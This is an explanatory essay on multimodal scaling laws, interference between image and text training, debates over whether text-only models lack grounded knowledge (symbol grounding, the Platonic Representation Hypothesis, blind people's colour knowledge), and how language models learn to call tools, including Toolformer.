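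The factor exp(cₘ(1 − hₘ)) represents capacity sharing, where hₘ is modality m's share of the training tokens. All three fitted values of cₘ are negative, so the model behaves as if it had fewer parameters for m when more of its training goes to other modalities. The last column below shows the effect on a modality that makes up 10 percent of the training tokens (1 − hₘ = 0.9).

| Modality | α (model size) | β (data) | c (capacity sharing) | Effective size at a 10% share |
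|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.34 | 0.34 | −0.46 | 0.66N |
| Images | 0.50 | 0.51 | −0.85 | 0.47N |
| Audio | 0.32 | 0.52 | −1.87 | 0.19N |

(The appendix gives 0.57 for the images' α.)

An 8-billion-parameter model whose training is one-tenth audio therefore has about the audio loss expected of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, before counting any effects on the data side. The scaling exponents also suggest that model size matters more for audio. As compute (C) increases, parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion for text and images, whereas for audio the best model size grows as C^0.62 and the best amount of data as only C^0.38.

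To see how the capacity penalty changes with size, rewrite the second term of the law as

(Aₘ/N^αₘ) · exp(−αₘcₘ(1 − hₘ))

The exponential doesn't depend on N. For text at a 10 percent share it equals about 1.15, so sharing adds 15 percent of A/N^α to the loss at every model size. This penalty shrinks as the model grows, because A/N^α does. With α at 0.34, ten times as many parameters cut the penalty to 46 percent of its original size, and a hundred times as many cut it to 21 percent.

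The penalty measured in parameters, however, doesn't shrink as models grow. The effective size is 0.66N for a model of any size, so the developer always needs about 1.5 times as many parameters to make up for sharing. This constant ratio is an assumption of the formula. When Khandelwal and colleagues refitted the law using only their smaller models, c for text varied between −0.42 and −0.71 with no steady trend.

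The transfer coefficient vₖ→ₘ measures how much training on k increases or reduces the effective data for m.

| Training on | Effect on text | Effect on images | Effect on audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | | −0.58 | −0.10 |
| Images | −0.56 | | −0.80 |
| Audio | +0.15 | +0.13 | |

For example, in a mixture of a trillion text tokens and 100 billion image tokens, images make up 9.1 percent of the total, and exp(−0.56 × 0.091) is 0.95. The text tokens are therefore equivalent to about 950 billion, a loss of roughly 50 billion. The image tokens lose a larger share of their value because text makes up 91 percent of the mixture, and they are equivalent to about 59 billion.

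These coefficients are less certain than the rest of the law. The two positive coefficients for audio vary so much between refits that Khandelwal and colleagues treat them as zero. Removing transfer from the law left its average error about the same, though the worst error rose from 2.2 to 2.6 percent. Removing capacity sharing raised the average error by 38 percent. Both terms depend on the share of other data in the mixture, so the fit may not separate their effects reliably.

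The last addition is repetition, which matters because good image and audio data are scarcer than text. The function is

φ(r) = 1 + R(1 − exp(−(r − 1)/R))

The total value of repeated passes, measured in passes over new data, equals 1 for a single pass and can never exceed 1 + R, however many passes the model makes. R was 1.00 for images and 1.76 for audio. A second pass over the same images is worth 63 percent of a pass over new ones, a third 23 percent and a fifth 3 percent. Removing this part of the law hurt the fit most, raising the average error by 49 percent. Earlier work found that models could train on the same text about four times with little harm, but mixture-of-experts models seem to overfit faster than dense ones, so model design may explain part of the difference.

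### What images cost in text performance

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, estimated how much more total compute a multimodal model needs to match the text loss of a text-only one. They trained mixture-of-experts models with 71 million to 3 billion active parameters on 250 billion tokens of text and up to 75 billion multimodal tokens. The multimodal model needed about 4.7 percent more compute with 10 multimodal tokens for every 100 text tokens, 9.8 percent more with 20, and 16.9 percent more with 30.

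These increases are smaller than the extra 10, 20 and 30 percent of compute needed to process the added tokens. With 30 multimodal tokens per 100 of text, the compute used on text could fall by about 10 percent without raising the text loss. The multimodal data must have helped the model with text, but not enough to offset the compute needed to process it. Some of this benefit may come from the captions and articles around the pictures. *More Than Seeing* (2026), a follow-up, keeps that text fixed to isolate the contribution of the images.

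We can't tell from these estimates whether the penalty changes with model size, because Wu and colleagues fitted curves of the same shape to every mixture, which makes the percentage the same at every size. Their benchmark results are more informative. When every model had seen the same amount of text, average accuracy on 16 text benchmarks was about the same with and without images at all six sizes. Models trained on images did better on text-only puzzles about mazes and maps. The smallest models gained almost nothing and the 3-billion-parameter model gained the most, so for this one skill the benefit of images seems to grow with model size.

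Larger models also learned more from examples in the prompt. Showing a model three solved image questions before the real one made no difference at 71 million active parameters but added 2.4 points at 3 billion.

Tong and colleagues trained models that both read and produce images. The models predict text in the usual way and learn to remove noise from corrupted pictures, which lets them generate a new picture from pure noise. In one comparison, every model received 520 billion tokens of text, and the multimodal models also received about as many tokens of other data. Adding raw video without accompanying text did not worsen predictions of ordinary web text and may have improved them slightly, but adding images with captions made them worse. On a second, less typical collection of text, all the mixtures did a little worse relative to the text-only model.

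Since the video was added to the text, this shows that the two can coexist in one network, but not that a developer with a fixed budget should replace text with video.

They also found that images need more data than language does. In their dense models, the best amount of data grew with training compute C as C^0.63 for images and C^0.53 for language, while the best model size grew as C^0.37 and C^0.47. A single network can't follow both rules. The ideal ratio of image to text data would be 14 times higher at 100 billion parameters than at 1 billion, and 51 times higher at a trillion. Mixture-of-experts models narrow the gap because their data exponents are closer, at 0.64 for images and 0.59 for language. By the same calculation, their ideal ratio would be about 5 times higher at 100 billion parameters than at 1 billion.

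Other studies don't find this asymmetry. Khandelwal and colleagues found that model size and data should grow in balance for both text and images. Wu and colleagues found that, with multimodal data, extra compute should go more to larger models than to more tokens, with exponents of 0.62 to 0.69 for the best model size. The three groups measured different losses on images, so the finding that images need more data may hold only for models that learn by removing noise.

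### When to add the images

Adding images after training on text creates a further problem. In *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026) trained models on the same text and captioned images but varied when they introduced the images. They call the two approaches early and late fusion, but all their models use the same kind of separately trained encoder, so the comparison is about timing.

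In one schedule, a model with 300 million parameters trained on text alone for most of the text budget, then on a mixture that was 78 percent image-caption data. Compared with mixing the data from the start (native training), this lowered its loss on captions by 0.100 but raised its loss on text by 0.125. For a model with a billion parameters, caption loss fell by only 0.063 and text loss rose by 0.133. In a fitted law covering models from 189 million to 3.5 billion parameters, the improvement on captions shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of parameters, while the increase in text loss stays the same. So native training looks better the larger the model, at least by this measure.

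The lower caption loss didn't reliably improve accuracy on questions about images either. In the most extreme schedule, the final stage had no text, and the smaller model's text loss rose from 3.4 to 6.3.

Khandelwal and colleagues saw something similar when they continued training a text-only model on a mixture that was one fifth text. Its text loss jumped and ended 0.19 above the law's prediction. With four fifths text, the prediction was off by only 0.03. A model first trained on text apparently needs plenty of text in later training to keep what it has learned.

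### Why the studies disagree about interference

The estimates differ widely. For the mixture with 30 multimodal tokens per 100 text tokens, if we treat the multimodal tokens as image tokens, the law from Khandelwal and colleagues predicts that the model would perform on text as if it had 90 percent of its parameters and 88 percent of its text data. Making up for both would take about 64 percent more total compute than text-only training. Wu and colleagues put the figure at 17 percent, and the video result from Tong and colleagues suggests almost no interference.

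Much of this probably comes from combining two tasks, producing images and understanding them. Khandelwal and colleagues trained on image-caption pairs in both orders, so their models learned both to caption pictures and to produce pictures from captions. When they refitted the effect of text on images separately for each task, it was +0.40 for understanding and −0.72 for generation. The combined figure of −0.58 does not show that learning text helps a model understand pictures. Wu and colleagues fed images in as patches and tested only understanding, where one would expect less interference.

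But image generation can't be the whole explanation, because Tong and colleagues' models also generate images. Their standard network gives text and image tokens separate feed-forward layers, which hold many of a network's parameters, so text and images compete less. Replacing shared layers with separate ones lowered text perplexity from 15.9 to 15.1. The refit also covers only the effect of text on images. Learning to generate images may be what hurts text, but that is a guess.

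Another cause is the wording of captions. The text attached to web images is often just a few words or a product name, and training on a lot of it makes a model worse at predicting normal prose. This would explain why captioned images did harm in the experiments by Tong and colleagues while raw video did not. They also compared several sources of captions and found that those least like ordinary web text did the most harm.

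Liew and colleagues found that, for predicting text, a token from an interleaved document was worth 0.77 of a plain text token, and a token from image-caption data only 0.44. Khandelwal and colleagues used only image-caption pairs as their image data, while Wu and colleagues included interleaved documents. Some of the apparent interference from images therefore comes from bad text, which developers can replace.

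The losses also cover different tokens. An image can take a thousand tokens and its caption perhaps twenty, so a loss averaged over all of them almost entirely measures how well the model predicts image tokens, and a large improvement in captioning would barely show. Shukor and colleagues studied models that output only text, so their image-caption loss measures something closer to understanding. Aghajanyan and colleagues averaged over both modalities, so a gain in one can hide a decline in the other.

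Studies also differ in how much of their data shows two modalities together. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, tested the effect of such paired data on small classifiers given images of digits and recordings of spoken digits. Some tasks depended on only the image or only the recording, and one required adding the two digits. Unpaired images and recordings helped with the single-modality tasks but never with the sum, where accuracy stayed at chance until the training data included about 2,900 paired examples. Raw video with no sound or text might likewise leave a model's text ability intact but teach it little about connecting words with pictures. Tong and colleagues found that captioned images, which harm text ability the most, were essential for answering questions about pictures.

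### The distance to frontier models

All of these models are small by current standards. The largest model that Khandelwal and colleagues used to fit their scaling law has 8.3 billion parameters, and Grok-4 has about 360 times as many. The biggest training runs in these studies took around 10²² FLOP, estimated as six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-6 Astra took nearly 100,000 times as much compute.

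Khandelwal and colleagues tested their law outside the range they fitted, and it predicted the losses of a 12.6-billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens to within 2.6 percent. They leave tests with far more than 10 billion active parameters, or more than a trillion tokens, to future work. They also use the law to plan a 120-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, which is 14 times as many parameters and 100 times as many tokens as the largest they used to fit it. The resulting plan leaves out a third of the available text and repeats the audio more than five times. They present this as an example of how to use the method, and they warn that the coefficients depend on the data, the tokenisers and the architecture.

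Errors also grow with the distance of the extrapolation. When they fitted the law to their two smallest models and used it to predict the text loss of the largest, about ten times bigger, the prediction was off by up to 4.9 percent. The effect of images on text is often smaller than that. At 10²¹ FLOP, the dense multimodal model from Tong and colleagues had a perplexity of 13.3 on web text, compared with 13.6 for the text-only one. Among mixture-of-experts models, the multimodal one did worse, with 12.3 compared with 12.0. Each difference is about 1 percent of the loss, so a law with errors of several percent can't predict whether images will slightly help or slightly hurt a much larger model's text performance.

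## Whether a model needs more than text

Even if images barely change how well a model predicts text, a model that has learned only from text might still lack something that general intelligence requires. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Text leaves out much of what there is to know about the world.
2. General intelligence requires some of what text leaves out.
3. A model can't recover it from more text, however large the model gets.
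4. Images, sound and other sensory data supply it.

A model needs image input to read a photo of a receipt. The dispute is over whether a model trained without images also reasons worse about the world when the situation is described in words. Even if large models can learn from text what images would have taught them, training on images might help small models learn it sooner, and so substitute for size.

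Text clearly leaves out particular facts, such as where the scratches are on your kitchen table. But people have written many times that wooden tables scratch and that a cup pushed off the edge will fall. The dispute is mostly about whether text also leaves out general knowledge of this kind.

### Symbols, dictionaries and an octopus

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the argument its best-known form in 1990. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary can look up any word, but will find only more Chinese words. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) defines it as how a system's symbols could mean something in themselves, without a person to interpret them.

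As *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) summarises Harnad's own solution, the senses let us tell things apart and sort them into categories, and those categories ground a basic set of words. We can define the rest by combining those words. Someone who has seen horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a description. So even on Harnad's view, only some words need a direct link to the senses. Harnad was writing about symbolic AI, programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and it's disputed how far the problem applies to neural networks.

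Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, apply the argument to language models. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are what speakers use those expressions to convey. Understanding a sentence means working out the intent behind it. A model trained only to predict text is trained on the expressions without the intents, so they argue that it can't learn how the two are connected.

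They illustrate this with an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the replies, and eventually cuts the cable and impersonates one of the speakers. Its small talk is convincing. When the other speaker describes a new coconut catapult, the octopus can only reply with something like "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help because it doesn't know what a stick is.

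This story combines two claims. The first is that training on language alone doesn't provide meaning, which follows almost directly if meaning is defined as a link to something outside language. We can't infer from it what the model will be unable to do. The second is a prediction that such a system would fail a sensitive enough test. When Bender and Koller tried the bear emergency on GPT-2, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!", whereas any current chatbot gives sensible advice.

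The chatbot's success is weaker evidence against the prediction than it might seem, because the web is full of advice about bears, while the octopus could learn only from two people's conversations. Bender and Koller's claim also covers only systems trained purely to predict text. Post-training adds people's ratings and the results of running code, which carry information about what speakers want and what effects their words have.

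The octopus also couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects. A text-only model can't either, because it has no way to receive the picture, but adding image input can take surprisingly little training. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) recounts a 2022 experiment that connected an already trained vision model to an already trained language model by training only a single linear projection between them. The combined system could caption images and answer questions about them. Such a simple connection probably wouldn't work if the language model's knowledge of words had no relation to how things look.

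### How much a child sees

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a more quantitative case in a 2024 interview. According to *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, a large language model trains on about 10¹³ tokens, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun puts the capacity of the optic nerve at about 20 megabytes per second, which gives

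16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 20 million bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

The child has therefore received over 50 times as much data as the model. LeCun concludes that most of what we learn comes from observing and interacting with the world.

The ratio isn't very stable. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports a version in which the text on the internet and what the child has seen each come to about 10¹⁴ bytes, so the child no longer has an advantage. The bigger problem is that bytes of raw signal don't measure how much there is to learn, since this calculation also credits a child with 72 gigabytes for staring at a blank wall for an hour.

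Children who are blind from birth receive none of this visual data, and they grow up to be as generally intelligent as other people. Vision therefore can't be necessary for general intelligence, at least in humans. Other senses may still be necessary, because blind children hear, touch, move around and talk with other people, and nobody has grown up with text alone.

The comparison with children seems stronger as an argument about efficiency. Frank (2023) notes that language models receive four or five orders of magnitude more language than children do. Children may need less because they learn from several senses at once, because they already have some knowledge, or because the language they hear is social. Sensory data can teach some things quickly. Scientific American reports that a basic model learned to match words to images from 61 hours of everyday video and sound. But matching words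 to images is only a small part of what a four-year-old can do.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct challenge to the claim that text can't supply the missing knowledge. It argues that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared model of the world. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are two sets of shadows, and a good enough learner could work out the objects from either. If that's right, a large enough text-only model would learn much the same things as one trained on images, and the main benefit of images would be faster learning.

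To test this, Huh and colleagues compared which things different models treat as similar. They took 1,024 Wikipedia images with their captions. For each image, they used a vision model to find the ten most similar images and a language model to find the ten captions most similar to its own. The alignment score is the average share of the ten that match. Language models that predicted text better had higher scores. The highest score was 0.16, or an average of 1.6 matches out of ten, compared with about 0.1 matches expected by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement with a lot left to explain.

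They also give a mathematical reason to expect convergence. It uses pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(a, b) = ln [P(a | b) / P(a)]

If gulls turn up near beaches 20 times as often as they do in general, the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of gulls and beaches is ln 20, or about 3.0. In contrastive training, a network learns to distinguish pairs that occurred together from random pairs. With enough data, the dot product of two of its vectors equals the PMI of the things they represent, plus a constant. If every event in the world produced exactly one image and one phrase, and no two events shared either, images of gulls and beaches would occur together exactly as often as the words do. A network trained on images and one trained on words would then both learn a PMI of 3.0 for this pair. The same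 would hold for every other pair, so the similarities between things would be the same in both networks.

Real images and captions don't match one to one, since many pictures can fit the same caption and each can be described in many ways. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that words may never fully convey a total solar eclipse, and that it's hard to draw "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that the information two modalities share may limit how closely their models can align. In line with this, more detailed captions raised the alignment scores.

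On this view, larger models should converge more because they can represent the best solution, while smaller models reach different approximations. But the measured trend is between convergence and how well a model predicts text, which depends on data and training as well as size.

### How closely vision and language models agree

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that the original test could detect only coarse agreement. With just 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. With millions of images, a vision model may pick a car photographed from the same angle, while a language model picks a caption about the same make of car. When they increased the collection to 15 million items, the score for one pairing of a vision model with a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models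 still scored 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections.

They also tested whether the trend continued in newer language models. On benchmarks of science, general knowledge, maths and logic, the newer models' alignment with vision levelled off instead of following the line fitted to older models. On two tests closer to plain text prediction, the trend partly continued.

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that much depends on the captions. They measured the correlation between 21 language models' scores on MMLU, the collection of exam questions, and their alignment with a vision model:

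| Captions | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia (short and noisy) | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| CC3M (short, written by a model) | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| DOCCI (long, written by people) | 0.66 | 0.001 |
| DOCCI, cut to a tenth of the length | 0.59 | 0.005 |

The trend held when a model shortened the detailed captions, so caption quality seems to matter more than length. There was no significant correlation with scores on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. The best pairs of vision and language models scored above 0.3 on good captions, higher than CLIP, a model trained specifically to match images with text. But pairs of models of the same modality scored about 0.5. The 21 models come from several developers, so these results don't isolate the effect of size.

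The two studies conflict less than they first appear to, because Herbst and colleagues also used collections of 1,024 items and so measured the same coarse kind of agreement. Koepke and colleagues accept that this agreement exists. On a large set of labelled photos, they found that vision and language models agreed 83 to 92 percent as much as two vision models did by a measure dominated by broad categories. The figure was only 51 to 58 percent by a measure that compares the full ordering of distances, and making captions longer than 100 to 250 words didn't help. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes that models converge on which items are related, but much less on the exact distances between them.

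For each word, there is a direction in which changing a model's internal state most increases its tendency to produce that word. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that a single rotation, fitted on some of the words, roughly maps one model's directions onto another's, including for words left out of the fitting. When the researchers rotated a word's direction from a text-only model and added it to a vision-language model's internal representation of part of an image, the second model reported a different object there. This shows that the directions affect what a model does, but it isn't evidence that text alone would have been enough, because the second model had already trained on images and text together.

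*Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) argues that the mismatch comes from the data and will remain at any scale. Gideoni and colleagues prove that an exact linear map between two models' concepts exists only if every linear relation in the first model also holds in the second. For example, if the vector for "zebra" equals "horse" plus "stripes" in the first model, the same must be true in the second. They then tested models on 15,455 analogies, such as king is to queen as man is to woman. Every text model put the right answer in its top ten more than 75 percent of the time, compared with less than 45 percent for every vision model.

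The test favours text, because its analogies come from a dataset made for words and many involve countries and cities, which are hard to photograph. It also rules out only an exact map, and a rough one may be good enough. On another measure in the paper, CLIP's image and text encoders differ almost as much as separately trained ones (2.9 compared with 3.3, where two text models score 1), yet CLIP is still very useful for matching pictures with captions.

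Two models can arrange the same knowledge differently, so a difference in arrangement doesn't show that either is missing anything. A better way to test whether text-only models lack knowledge about the visible world is to ask them about it, or to see how much help they need before they can answer questions about pictures.

### What people blind from birth know about colour

Colour is a hard case for learning from language because only sight detects it. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked people to sort and compare animals by size, shape, skin texture and colour. Blind and sighted people largely agreed on everything except colour. The difference on colour was surprising because sighted people find it the easiest of these features to put into words. The blind participants seemed to infer an animal's appearance from its kind and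 habitat more than from remembered descriptions.

A follow-up by Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs are red. But they reasoned about colour much as sighted people did. Both groups expected two bananas, or two stop signs, to match in colour more often than two cars, and gave similar explanations for why.

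So blind people learned more from language about how colour works than about which colour each thing is. A language model should have less trouble learning which colour things are, because it reads far more text than anyone hears and will see bananas described as yellow thousands of times. Models also learn how colours relate to one another. Huh and colleagues reproduced an earlier finding that the distances between colour words in language models closely match the differences people perceive between those colours. The earlier study also found that the match improved as models grew. With more text and larger size, then, models can learn much of what one might expect only sight to teach about colour.

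None of this shows whether a blind person or a language model knows what red looks like. If Harnad's idea of meaning includes that experience, tests of ability can't settle the question. For practical purposes, a comparison with people who gain sight later may be more useful. Huh and colleagues cite a study of children who were born blind and later given sight. The children couldn't immediately recognise by sight the shapes they knew by touch, but they quickly learned to do so. The language models that needed only a simple projection to work with images are in a somewhat similar position.

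### Visual abilities learned from text

In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested how much training on text contributes to a model's later ability with images. They trained language models with 340 million, 1 billion, 3 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They then attached the same kind of image encoder to each model and trained them all on the same million captioned images and 3.5 million instruction examples, about 2 million of which included images. They tested the resulting models on 16 benchmarks of questions about images.

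Larger models and models that had read more text generally did better. The pattern varied with the task:

- Scores for general image questions and for science and maths questions rose with both model size and the amount of text.
- Scores for reading text and charts depended much more on size than on the amount of text.
- On counting, spatial and visual puzzle tasks, the largest models gained the most from extra text, while the smaller ones levelled off early.

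Larger models gain more visual ability from the same text, at least over this range. This is evidence that scaling text training can recover knowledge about the visible world.

The kind of training text also mattered. Han and colleagues varied the share of reasoning-heavy text, such as code, maths and science, in 3-billion-parameter models. Scores on images kept improving until reasoning-heavy text made up about 75 percent of the training data. A small amount of text describing how things look was important, but adding more soon stopped helping. The best mixture in a wider search was about 60 percent reasoning and 15 percent visual description. The researchers then trained two 7-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each. The model with more reasoning text averaged 38.6 percent on the image benchmarks, compared with 37.3 percent for the model whose mixture was chosen for language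 tasks.

Han and colleagues conclude that visual reasoning comes mostly from text, while perception depends more on the image encoder and the training with images. Reasoning text helped by a similar amount with all three encoders tested, but scores on perception tasks varied with the encoder. Removing perception examples from the final training hurt chart reading and general image questions most. The division isn't sharp, since it rests partly on correlations of only 0.33 to 0.37 between the types of task that are supposed to belong together.

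There are several reasons for caution about the results:

- Every model trained on images before the tests, so they show that text prepares a model to learn vision, and not that text can replace it.
- Models can answer some image questions without looking. Han and colleagues describe a way of training models on visual instructions without the images, and use it to show how models "hack" visual tasks with language.
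- Many of the differences between text mixtures are small. The whole search for the best mixture produced scores between 30.7 and 32.7 percent, and every run used the same random seed.
- More reasoning text may partly change a model's style. Going from no code-reasoning text to nothing else made the models' explanations six times longer, but a judge model still rated only 9.5 percent of them as logically sound, up from 4.5.

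They also studied only still images, and only models whose image encoder was added after the language model was trained. Models might learn less about motion from text, and a model trained on text and images together from the start might learn the same things differently.

### Training with real images or blank padding

If models learn this much from text, images may have little left to add. Measuring what images add requires changing them while keeping the accompanying text the same. *More Than Seeing* does this with six pairs of models, ranging from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters, all trained from scratch on the same 250 billion tokens of text and 75 billion tokens of image-text data. In each pair, one model receives real images, while the other receives identical blank padding in place of every image patch but still gets the captions and the articles around the images.

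The images made almost no difference to loss on ordinary text. At matched compute, the padded model's text loss ranged from 0.10 percent lower to 0.13 percent higher than the image model's, and averaged 0.006 percent lower. The best split of compute between model size and data was also nearly the same. The interference that other studies measured therefore doesn't appear in these models, which read images but don't generate them.

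On the text in image-text examples, the images helped, and the benefit grew. The paper measures it as

(loss with padding − loss with images) / loss with images

The benefit rose from 3.35 percent to 8.09 percent as the compute spent on image-text data increased 24-fold. In the fitted power law, ten times the compute multiplies the benefit by about 1.8. A separate fit gives a factor of 1.6 for ten times as many parameters and 2.0 for ten times as much image-text data. By this measure, larger models benefit more from images.

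But this number is easy to overinterpret, because the growing benefit combines two effects that the loss can't separate. One is that seeing a photo makes its caption easier to guess, and a more capable model gets more out of the photo. The other is whatever the model has learned about the world from images.

Tests without any images are better for that. The researchers gave both models in each pair 15 general language benchmarks and 15 spatial ones, such as following a route described in words. The table shows average scores in percent:

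| Active parameters | Language, images | Language, padding | Spatial, images | Spatial, padding | Spatial gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71 million | 22.0 | 22.0 | 15.4 | 15.1 | 0.3 |
| 128 million | 24.3 | 24.3 | 24.3 | 20.7 | 3.6 |
| 340 million | 30.0 | 29.3 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| 590 million | 34.0 | 34.4 | 28.1 | 27.0 | 1.2 |
| 874 million | 37.0 | 36.6 | 30.3 | 29.1 | 1.2 |
| 3 billion | 46.3 | 45.8 | 44.3 | 39.9 | 4.4 |

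General language ability was about the same with and without images. Spatial reasoning improved a little with images but much more with model size. As the padded models got larger, their spatial reasoning scores rose from 15 to 40 percent without any images.

I don't think the data support the conclusion that the spatial gain grows with model size, even though the largest model has the largest gain. Each row comes from a single pair of training runs, and the gain rises and falls as size increases. It also varied during training, from −0.2 to 4.4 points across 13 checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter pair. The average over those checkpoints was 1.9 points, which is less than the final gain at 128 million parameters.

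The benefit was also limited to certain skills. Averaged over the training of the largest pair, images added 2.9 points on locating objects, 3.0 on navigation and 5.2 on a block-stacking puzzle. On spatial relations, geometry and everyday physical knowledge, the average difference was within 0.6 points of zero. The skills that improved all involve keeping track of where several things are, whereas a model can often answer questions that test the other skills from facts and rules it has read.

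Training with images helped on the block-stacking puzzle, but the benefit was limited. A model has to write out a complete sequence of legal moves that builds a given tower. The largest model trained with images succeeded 27.6 percent of the time, compared with 21.0 percent for the padded model. On towers of 5 to 12 blocks, the figures were 16.6 and 13.0 percent. No image model with 590 million parameters or fewer solved any of these towers. The largest image model stopped with a legal but unfinished plan less often than the padded model (523 responses compared with 1,121). But it attempted moves that weren't possible at that point more than twice as often (882 compared with 427), often by trying to pick up a block that had another on top.

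So images helped in ways that this amount of text did not, mostly with keeping track of objects and positions. More text might provide the same help, since the padded models were still improving when training ended.

### Vision training and text scores in larger models

Larger models may also be better at learning vision without losing language ability. In an early example from 2023, Driess, Xia and colleagues built PaLM-E, a model for images, language and robot control, by training existing PaLM language models of three sizes on visual and robotic tasks. The smallest version, with 12 billion parameters, lost about 87 percent of its original performance on text-generation tasks, while the largest, with 562 billion, lost about 4 percent.

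This evidence comes from one model family and one training recipe, and a better mixture of data might have protected the small model. Liew and colleagues, using far smaller models, found that adding images late in training raised text loss by about the same amount at every size. Forgetting may shrink only at much larger sizes, or the same rise in loss may make benchmark scores collapse in small models but not in larger ones.

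A few developers report that vision training improves text scores. Huh and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2023 finding that training a language model jointly with vision improved its performance on language tasks. Moonshot AI's technical report on Kimi K2.5 (2026) says that after reinforcement learning on visual tasks, the model's scores rose by about two points on each of three text-only tests, two of knowledge and science and one of long documents. This is direct evidence of transfer from vision training to text, but more reinforcement learning of any kind might have raised the scores. A control like the one in *More Than Seeing*, with the same amount of extra training on text problems, would show how much of the improvement came from the images.

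### What models get wrong in images

Even models trained on images make mistakes that people rarely make. Gideoni and colleagues write that vision-language models have trouble telling whether two circles overlap, completing visual analogies, and matching pictures to captions that use similar words but mean different things. The models also miscount the legs on a three-legged chicken.

In the chicken example, a model can give more weight to what it has read about chickens than to the picture. Knowledge from text usually helps a model understand images, but it can make the model worse at noticing exceptions. Adding more text could strengthen the expectation that chickens have two legs.

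Gideoni and colleagues think that many of these failures come from poor translation between a model's vision and language parts, and that increasing size alone won't fix them. In one experiment, a combined model failed to recognise a concept that its vision and language parts had each learned, because the concept was missing from the paired images and text used to join them. Models built from better-aligned parts also made fewer errors of the kinds listed, but this is a correlation, and those parts may have been better in other ways that explain the difference.

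The tests behind the list of failures date from 2022 to 2025, so they are weak evidence about the frontier models of late 2026, which may no longer make some of these mistakes. Repeating the tests on models of several sizes, with many unusual objects like the chicken, would show whether larger models process images more accurately or just have more knowledge of how things usually look.

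## What tools add to a model and how it learns to use them

To use a tool, a model only has to write a request and read the reply. The tool stays outside the network, whereas images have to pass through it.

### One tool call, step by step

Suppose the model has the receipt's total, 109.75, and the tax rate of 8.25 percent, and its harness offers a calculator.

1. The harness puts a description of the calculator into the model's input. The description gives the tool's name, its purpose and the arguments it takes.
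2. The model predicts tokens as usual. If it has learned to use tools, the likeliest continuation is a structured call, which contains the calculator's name and the expression 109.75 * 0.0825 in a format that a program can read.
3. The harness detects the end of the call, pauses the model and runs the calculator.
4. The harness adds the result, 9.054375, to the model's input.
5. The model goes on predicting. With 9.054375 in its input, "9.05" is an easy continuation.

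If the call contains a mistake, the harness can return an error message and let the model try again. But the model can still choose the wrong tool or ignore the result.

Tool descriptions are ordinary text. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) includes a prompt with instructions to use a Python interpreter for maths, and a search engine and a page reader for facts. *Tool usage* describes a program that can give a model any Python function as a tool. Descriptions take up space in the input, so some systems with very many tools first search for the relevant ones and describe only those, according to *TInR* (2026).

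Unlike a calculator, a code interpreter can keep variables from one call to the next. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use such an interpreter in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, so the model can define a function in one call and apply it in the next.

### Computation, information and effects

Tools can let a model compute exactly, get new information or act on the world outside the conversation. A calculator computes exact results from numbers the model already has. A search engine can find information that is in neither the model's input nor its parameters. Other tools take actions, such as submitting a tax return. Many tools do more than one of these. For example, a code editor can change a file, run tests on it and return the errors.

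A larger model might need less help with arithmetic or remembering facts, but a model of any size needs a tool to take an action such as filing a tax return.

### Toolformer

*PruneTIR* (2026) lists three ways to get a model to use tools: prompting, fine-tuning on examples, and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning needs many examples, which are expensive if people write them. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) had a model produce its own examples.

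They started with GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, and a collection of ordinary web text. After seeing a handful of examples, the model proposed tool calls at many points in the text. The researchers ran all the calls and kept one only if

L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

L⁺ is the model's loss on the text that follows when it has seen the call and its result. L⁻ is the lower of its losses with no call and with the call but no result. τ is a threshold. So a call was kept only if its result made the following text noticeably easier to predict.

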